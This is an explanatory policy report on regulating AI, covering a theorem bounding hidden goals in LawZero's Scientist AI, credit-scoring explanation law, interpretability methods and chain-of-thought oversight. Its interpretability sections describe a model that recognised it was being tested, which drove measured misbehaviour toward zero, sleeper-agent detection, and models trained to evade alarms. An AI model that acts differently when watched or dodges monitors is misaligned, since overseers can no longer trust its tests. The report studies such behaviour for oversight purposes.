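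*R* and *C* are defined using narrow bands of randomly initialised Predictors with similar scores on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. If *R* were at most one in a billion and *C* at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

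The proof takes only a few lines, multiplying the two quantities and summing over the bands. The paper describes the theorem as algebraic once one grants that *C* is limited. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on how small *C* and *R* are, and in practice nobody can compute either directly.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. This might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

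The authors offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the same network would judge all 10,000 messages, so its errors probably would not be independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that emotional dependence is harmless, could cause most of them. The authors agree that such a systematic error would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare but have not established this for any specific case.

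They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. In an appendix, they add a geometric argument that dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows. They also note that this advantage can collapse if the training objective barely penalises the harmful errors.

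A simpler result does not depend on *C* being small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal one, so the system will be safe if the ideal Predictor is safe behind the guardrail. But this result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that developers build on top of it, or interactions between several Predictors.

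The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Predictor's estimates rather than by what would really happen. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is poisonous, a Predictor that predicts it is safe does not count as dangerous. Someone must still specify the harm, which the authors call a very difficult question and do not resolve.

### What outsiders could test

The safety case rests on several assumptions, and outsiders would need different kinds of access to test them.

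| Assumption | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| The software separates claims from facts correctly | Check a sample of records, given access to the data |
| The Predictor treats "X is true" as a statement about the world, not about what people say | Question the Predictor and compare its answers |
| Nothing in training rewards consequences | Inspect the training code and the records of how developers chose between versions; the Predictor's answers reveal little |
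| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band (*R* is small) | Disprove it by finding many of them, but not confirm it by finding none |
| Training does not favour dangerous Predictors much (*C* is small) | Look for warning signs inside the training process, but not measure *C* |
| The ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Test approximations, because nobody can compute the ideal Predictor |

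Bengio and colleagues propose experiments to test several of these assumptions. Testers could present the same claim to the Predictor once as a fact and once as something a person said, then try paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Developers could further train an ordinary language model with LawZero's data format and objective, and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

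To test whether *R* is small, researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. They would also need to know how common dangerous Predictors are among untrained networks with the same scores, which is hard to find out because a random network almost never scores well. The paper suggests that sampling methods from statistical physics might help. To look for signs that *C* is large, they could check whether measurements available during training predict which Predictors are dangerous, using some stand-in definition of "dangerous". If they do, training might be favouring the dangerous ones.

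The paper reports no results from these experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating each component as it went. So far, the published safety case consists of a theorem and arguments for its assumptions, with no measurements of a trained Scientist AI.

### Objections and replies

Armstrong's worry that a tool's best plan may involve creating an agent also applies to Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even though training involved no reward. A plan that is very likely to succeed may resemble one that an agent would choose and exploit the same loopholes. The paper suggests asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, and having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer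 would do harm.

Fornasiere and colleagues would limit a public version to factual questions and forbid questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD in the user's position. This would block an obvious route to dangerous plans, but also many useful forecasts, since much of economics and politics concerns what people will do.

A user might also turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, as developers did with text predictors. As a guardrail against this, the 2025 paper proposes using another copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests. But the guardrail depends on the software around the Predictor, so anyone who obtained the Predictor itself could run it without that protection.

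Another objection is that a Predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts will be less accurate. If it forecasts a traffic jam and drivers take another road, the jam may never happen. LawZero replies that the Predictor can be asked what would happen if it published each possible forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. One difficulty is that real data show only what followed the forecast that somebody published. Bengio and colleagues suggest also training the Predictor on toy cases in which forecasts change outcomes.

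LawZero claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper gives a reason to expect the two to go together, since a Predictor that lies about harm also scores worse on the training objective. But the claim is unproven for many of the most important questions until someone solves the problem of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Safety also trades off against usefulness, because a cautious guardrail will withhold some harmless answers.

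Critics may also doubt that a passive system can do good science, which depends on choosing what to investigate. The 2025 paper proposes that the system suggest experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories, and that people carry them out. Bengio and colleagues would also let the scaffolding search databases or run simulations and give the results to the Predictor, as long as nobody trains the Predictor to influence the world through these tools.

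This preserves some of the advantage that Gwern saw in systems that choose their own data. It does not remove his economic objection, because the people who approve and run experiments may still be the slowest part of the process. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate this delay. They argue that a Predictor could match a language model's predictive abilities given the same architecture, data and computing power, but they have not tested this.

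A Predictor might also hold information that it never expresses. The design requires it to reason through explicit statements whose probabilities people can check, which should make a goal harder to hide. Its proponents concede that this solves only part of the problem.

### What a regulator could certify today

The 2025 paper expresses hope that policymakers will "favor this safer path", but does not call for governments to require Scientist AI. It does call for legislation and international treaties to deal with misuse, including turning the system into an agent. Bengio (2025) also emphasised the need for regulation in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published that April.

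A regulator with access to a developer's code, data and records could certify some facts about how the developer built a system. Inspectors could check that training used no rewards based on users' reactions or later events, and that the data distinguished claims from observations. They could also test whether the guardrail withheld answers above its stated risk threshold, and whether events that the Predictor rated 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

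Inspectors could not certify that the Predictor had no hidden goals, because they could not reliably quantify the safety bound. Any certificate would also become invalid if somebody trained the Predictor further with ordinary reinforcement learning, because that would break consequence invariance. Firms would have a strong reason to do this, since reinforcement learning has made other models much more capable.

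Using Scientist AI to monitor existing agents would require less certainty. A regulator could have testers plant harmful actions among harmless ones, then measure how many the monitor caught that other safeguards missed and how often it raised false alarms. The 2025 paper argues that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so even a good result might not last as agents improved.

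## Credit scoring: a law that requires reasons for decisions

Regulators have far more evidence about credit scoring than about Scientist AI. Lenders have used statistical models for decades, and since 1976 US law has required them to give refused applicants specific reasons. That duty comes close to requiring models that people can interpret.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The duty to give reasons is part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending. Congress expected that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their refusals, and that applicants who knew the reasons could correct mistakes or improve their credit.

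Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official comments, in the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Comment for 1002.9*, add that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant cannot tell whether it was too short.

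This is an outcome rule, since it leaves the choice of model to the lender, but the CFPB concluded that it also rules out some designs. In a 2022 policy circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the bureau said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. Lenders can compute explanations after a decision, but they must be able to check these against the model, which the bureau warned "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

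A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with lenders who tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not specific enough. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop, not just write "purchasing history".

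### What is still in force in 2026

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". It raised no specific objection to either circular.

The circulars had only interpreted the law, and both the act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons. A lender with an unreadable model therefore has the same legal duty as in 2022, but it has less guidance, and the regulator has said it is reducing enforcement. State officials and other federal agencies can still enforce the act.

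The bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the amendment removed all references to disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. The changes took effect in July and left the duty to give reasons in place. Two organisations sued over them in October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

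Some states are adding requirements. From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and to let them correct errors, as Crosman explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

### A model that anyone can add up

The simplest way to meet the duty is to use a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Lenders have traditionally used scorecards. In this invented example, an applicant needs 95 points:

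| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 50; one: 35; two or more: 10 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30%: 40; 30–70%: 25; over 70%: 10 |
| Age of oldest account | Over ten years: 30; three to ten years: 20; under three years: 5 |

An applicant with one late payment, low credit use and a two-year-old account scores 35 + 40 + 5 = 80, so the lender refuses her. She would have scored 95 with no late payments, or with a four-year-old account. The main reason for the refusal could be either the late payment or the age of her account.

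The official comments let the lender choose between at least two methods. It can look for the factor on which she falls furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| | Late payments | Credit use | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Average of those who just passed | 47 | 37 | 11 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 28 | 22 |

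With the first method, the main reason is her late payment, which puts her 12 points behind. With the second, it is her short credit history, which puts her 17 points behind. Both answers are accurate and comply with the regulation, but they suggest different steps for her to take. Making the model readable doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the reason depends on whom the lender compares her with.

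Real scorecards can be more flexible and still readable. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes one that sorts factors into groups, scores each group and combines the results. One factor is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness. An estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points of risk, while one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The training method prevents the model from treating a worse estimate as a sign of lower risk.

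### Explanations computed afterwards

A lender can instead use a complex model, such as a neural network, and compute an explanation for each refusal. One method makes small changes to the applicant's data, observes how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another compares the applicant with an average applicant. A third searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt.

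These methods can disagree for the same reason as the two scorecard methods. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both high debts and a short credit history. An applicant is just over the debt limit but years short of the minimum credit history. Testing small changes to her data will identify debt as the reason for her refusal. But if the average applicant has similar debts and a much longer history, comparing her with the average will identify history as the reason.

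A more serious difficulty with an opaque model is that the explanation may not match what the model does. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, notes that an explanation which agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model's predictions may rely on different factors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether people will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

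Explanations computed after a decision can still expose faults. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), one such explanation showed that the only problem with a credit application was a missing credit record. A lender could investigate this without understanding the whole model.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

If readable models predicted much worse than opaque ones, a rule requiring them would make lenders refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Rudin argues that there is often no trade-off between readability and accuracy for structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for income or number of late payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team could read the results, which helped them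 correct errors in the data and significantly improve the predictions.

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the best-known US credit score, held a public competition and released about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 factors. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the organisers wanted a black box and an explanation of how it worked, but one team sent a fully readable model instead. That model, a scorecard that Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, later described, won FICO's Recognition Award.

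An even simpler entry had two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that the entry was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. That difference amounts to about 200 more mistakes for every 10,000 applicants. A regulator would have to decide whether easier checking was worth the extra mistakes.

The challenge is also weak evidence about other kinds of credit data. FICO limited it to people already considered at risk of default, and the data came from credit records rather than, say, shopping habits. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018), based on work with models at the bank BBVA, describes the balance between accuracy and readability as an unsolved problem. It proposes training a readable copy of the complex model and using the copy to make decisions. Chen and colleagues also concluded fairly cautiously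 in 2021 that flexible and carefully designed scorecards "may not lose accuracy".

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which a company must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy, and predicts that this would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. A regulator would have to define "similar" and "readable", and Rudin says that no definition of interpretability works for every field. Her weaker rule would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Regulators would need to know much less in advance, and the reports would provide the evidence needed to judge the stricter rule.

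### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

FICO's judges partly measured whether people understood the explanations. Data scientists saw an explanation without the model's prediction and tried to work out what the model would predict. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. But someone can predict a model's output perfectly without noticing that the output is wrong.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether people notice such errors. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight factors, with its formula either shown or hidden,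 and the fifth had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed.

The two-factor formula included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-factor model. The model greatly overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who could not (*p* = 0.003).

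The later experiments showed when this happened:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula reduce correction of the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

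Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested ordinary people on one kind of model, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. Still, their results are evidence against assuming that a readable model makes its users more vigilant.

The researchers themselves did benefit from being able to read the model. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. An inspector with enough time could look for similar weaknesses in a scorecard before a lender used it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues that found a similar pattern in organisations, which often used explanations for internal troubleshooting rather than showing them to users.

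Inspectors also need more than the model to find discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A scorecard would show how many points these records were worth, but an inspector would need data on different groups of applicants to see which groups the records disadvantaged. Since July 2026, Regulation B has offered less support for acting on such a finding.

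### Why credit scoring was an easier case

A credit model has one narrow task, and everyone can agree on what counts as a wrong prediction. Lenders have records of many past loans, so an analyst can train a scorecard and a neural network on the same data and easily compare them. The records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a recession can make old patterns unreliable. But lenders can see mistakes within a few years, and they can replace a scorecard without rebuilding their business.

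A general-purpose AI model has no single task on which to measure its accuracy, and the harms that most worry people have few or no past cases. It also has no readable alternative, because nobody has a scorecard that can write software or hold a conversation. Rudin's stricter rule would therefore allow the black box. A rule that banned black boxes even where no readable alternative exists would ban the whole technology.

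Testing is harder as well. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that safety tests work for cars because physics connects the test to other situations. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 35 miles per hour should also protect them at lower speeds. They contrast this with a chatbot in a children's toy. Suppose every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help", and no safe request does. The chatbot could pass by refusing any request with that word, then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger and more varied test would catch this shortcut, but the regulator could not be sure of catching every shortcut without knowing what the network had learned.

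## Reading the inside of large models: whether interpretability scales

A regulator would have to look inside a chatbot's network to find out which shortcuts it relies on. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to make this possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Predicting behaviour on any input is far more ambitious than achieving one practical goal, and since 2025 leading researchers have openly disagreed about which to pursue.

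### Why a network is hard to read

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Each neuron produces one of these numbers, and early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Some neurons in image models did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that researchers found a "car detector" that responded to wheels below the body of a car. But when he and his colleagues studied language models, they found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas.

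The usual explanation is superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it represents each concept as a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics: dogs as (1, 0), law as (0, 1) and French as (0.7, 0.7). Both neurons respond to French, so neither has a single meaning. Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could also come from a text about both dogs and law, such as a report on a dog-bite lawsuit. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

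Nobody wrote these concepts down, so researchers have no list to check their guesses against. They break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. The right guess may be one that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

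Even careful tests can fail to expose a wrong explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives an example involving networks trained on group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. In 2023, one team explained the method these networks used. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete. These were toy networks, which are far easier to study than a commercial chatbot.

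### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for untangling superposition. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder, a separate network, to describe each list of activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a large dictionary. An encoder decides how much of each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features together to rebuild the original list. In one common version, training tries to minimise

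error + *λ* × (sum of the feature amounts)

where the error is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, and *λ* sets how strongly training favours short descriptions.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three topics above, and the activations are (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder can rebuild them perfectly from one unit of French, or from 0.7 units each of dogs and law. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first description and 0.14 for the second, so training favours French. Choosing the description with fewer topics is usually sensible, because most texts involve only a few of the things a model knows about. For the dog-bite lawsuit, that choice is wrong, and the low error doesn't reveal the mistake.

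Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, typically by looking at passages that activate it strongly. Anthropic uses AI models for much of this work. The company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, which is about 3% of the total if Amodei's figure of a billion is right. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

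A linear probe is simpler, but the researcher has to know what to look for. To detect harmful requests, a researcher collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records the model's activations for each, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the first activation averages 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, while the second averages the same for both, the probe will use the first and flag a request when it exceeds about 2. Because a probe finds correlations, it might detect rudeness instead of harm if all the harmful examples were also rude.

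Researchers can also use the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector. They add it to the activations while the model runs to strengthen a concept, or subtract it to weaken the concept.

### Amodei's target and DeepMind's change of course

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei described the goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would produce such a scan within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too late, because extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

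Amodei's main practical evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He still opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

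Meanwhile, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild activations from a few features. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that December, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The reconstruction error was falling, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what an autoencoder with that error would be good for.

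The team then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. It had expected readable features to make a detector more robust. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

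*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports that decision. Autoencoders occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. They also looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods later gave similar results. One plausible reason is that an autoencoder loses information, so a probe built on one can use only what it captured, while an ordinary probe can use all the activations.

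Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. For example, they revealed that models have features representing whether the model knows facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers altered these features, a model would invent facts about unfamiliar people or claim not to know the answers to simple questions. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because autoencoders can be weak at acting on known concepts but very good at discovering unknown ones.

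In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. It would instead judge methods by "proxy tasks", which can be measured on today's models and stand in for problems expected in future ones. Its leading example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

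The Sonnet case matters to regulators because an outcome test had stopped working and access to the model's internals partly fixed it. But the true rate may not be 8%. The steering removed only some of the model's awareness of being tested, and Nanda's team notes that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness or from a side effect of the steering.

### The case for full understanding

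Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself. He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing occasional messages. Each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that future AI may differ greatly from current models, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to fail.

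Gao agreed with Nanda's team that researchers need to measure their progress, and thought they could. For example, they can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanation predicts, then see whether the model performs as well as before. But he admitted that the strictest measures researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero". Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to make them stricter over time.

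One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable. To be certain of any answer about a model, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and the network contains too much detail for that. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may also compensate, which muddles the result. If researchers settle for fairly robust answers instead, the commenter thought, their work differs little from the pragmatic kind.

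Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that if developers use a detector's warnings to decide how to change a model, they may end up with a model whose problem is harder to detect. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. Critics also distrust proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken", and Nanda's team itself gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test containing such thoughts but miss real strategic deception.

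Nanda's team describes ambitious research as one bet among several and does not want it to stop. The two sides mainly disagree about what additional researchers should work on. Neither side claims that anyone can fully read a large model today.

### Models built to be readable

Some of Gao's optimism comes from models that his team designed to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

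They tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, freezing every other part of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability.

One task was to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. When the researchers removed only this circuit, performance collapsed.

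A second circuit averaged a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would strengthen it. Both changes made the model close the list incorrectly. Correctly predicting mistakes on inputs outside the original task is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

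These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At that ratio, a $100 million training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large commercial models have billions. They consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way, so a rule requiring the design now would amount to a ban on frontier models.

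Human effort is another limit. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had chosen tasks that looked simple. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to reduce the compute needed: training sparse models more efficiently, or extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which type of quotation mark to use and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. Both models had only four layers. Researchers might later train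 a sparse model to match a large model only on a narrow subject such as deception, which would take less compute than trying to explain everything.

### Results from 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (October 2026), reviewed 138 studies of autoencoders. One compared ways to make a model with eight billion weights answer in a chosen language. Steering with ordinary activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of correct language and relevance, while the same method using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two used different layers of the model, which may explain part of the gap.

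More troubling for anyone hoping to certify models, features from a trained model and from one with random weights received similar interpretability scores in several settings. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score cannot show that researchers have found what a model learned.

Testing an explanation by intervening in the network is better, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which researchers altered a pattern inside a model and its answer changed as they expected. The change worked through a route in the network that had been dormant until they intervened, so the test didn't show how the model normally produced its answer.

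The survey by Barez and colleagues, from November 2026, includes some successes. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. In one study, internal features linked to this problem sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did. In another, a model's activations before further training helped predict how well aligned it would be afterwards.

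AI agents that investigate other models, however, gained no clear benefit from current interpretability tools. The most detailed methods remain impractical for frontier models. Many of these models now route each input through a few of their many "expert" subnetworks, which gives researchers far more possible paths to trace. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding mechanisms makes systems safer "largely untested". With 2027 only weeks away, interpretability is still far from reliably detecting most model problems.

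### What "interpretable" could mean in a rule

A law that requires a model to be interpretable could mean that the developer must explain completely how it works. Only a complete explanation would let a regulator conclude that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and nobody can give a complete explanation of a large model. Barez and colleagues imagine a developer who examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. In practice, the developer might not know what share it had examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly where they looked and which tools they used.

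Nanda has a more modest hope. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he suggested that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people manage, if they also use other safeguards. That could be very valuable to a developer, but it would not justify certifying that a model has no hidden goals.

A law could instead require a reliable alarm for a few known problems. The evidence partly supports this approach. Linear probes can detect harmful requests with little computation, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used activations to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour during ordinary tests. A regulator could test such an alarm as it would a Scientist AI monitor, on cases the developer had never seen, without having to understand the network.

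The acceptable error rate would depend on how rare the problem is. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and an alarm catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Such an alarm could work well for choosing which requests to examine more closely, but badly for automatically banning users.

Building an alarm also requires examples of the problem, and researchers have few natural examples of a model deliberately deceiving its developer. Alarms may fail on new slang or in other languages, often without any sign of it. Further training can change the activations an alarm relies on, so testers would have to repeat their checks after each update. They would also need to know whether the developer had trained the model against the alarm, since this could teach the model to avoid setting it off.

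The evidence is strongest for a third meaning, that investigators can find useful clues in a model's internals. A clue can be useful even if it is often wrong, because investigators can test it in other ways. The steering of Sonnet 4.5, the search for planted flaws, and the discovery of features that track what a model knows all worked this way.

Outside investigators need access to a model's weights and activations to use such clues. OpenAI published the weights of its sparse models, so anyone can check those circuits, but most frontier developers keep theirs private. A regulator could require developers to give qualified investigators access without deciding whether Gao or Nanda is right about full understanding. Naming the tools investigators must use would be unwise, because researchers developed most of them for transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models,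 and Barez and colleagues say it is unclear how many will work on future designs.

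## Visible reasoning: the proposal to restrict designs that think in unreadable form

Nobody can yet fully read a large model's internals, so overseers rely heavily on the chain of thought it writes. Models write this text because of how developers currently build them, which could change. In September 2026, press reports suggested that OpenAI had begun to build models differently. Some researchers now want companies or governments to rule out designs that reason in unreadable form, before anyone knows how much harm those designs would do.

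### Why models write out hard reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through its layers in order, never back to an earlier layer, so a model with 100 layers can do only about 100 steps in sequence before it must produce a token. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the first layer.

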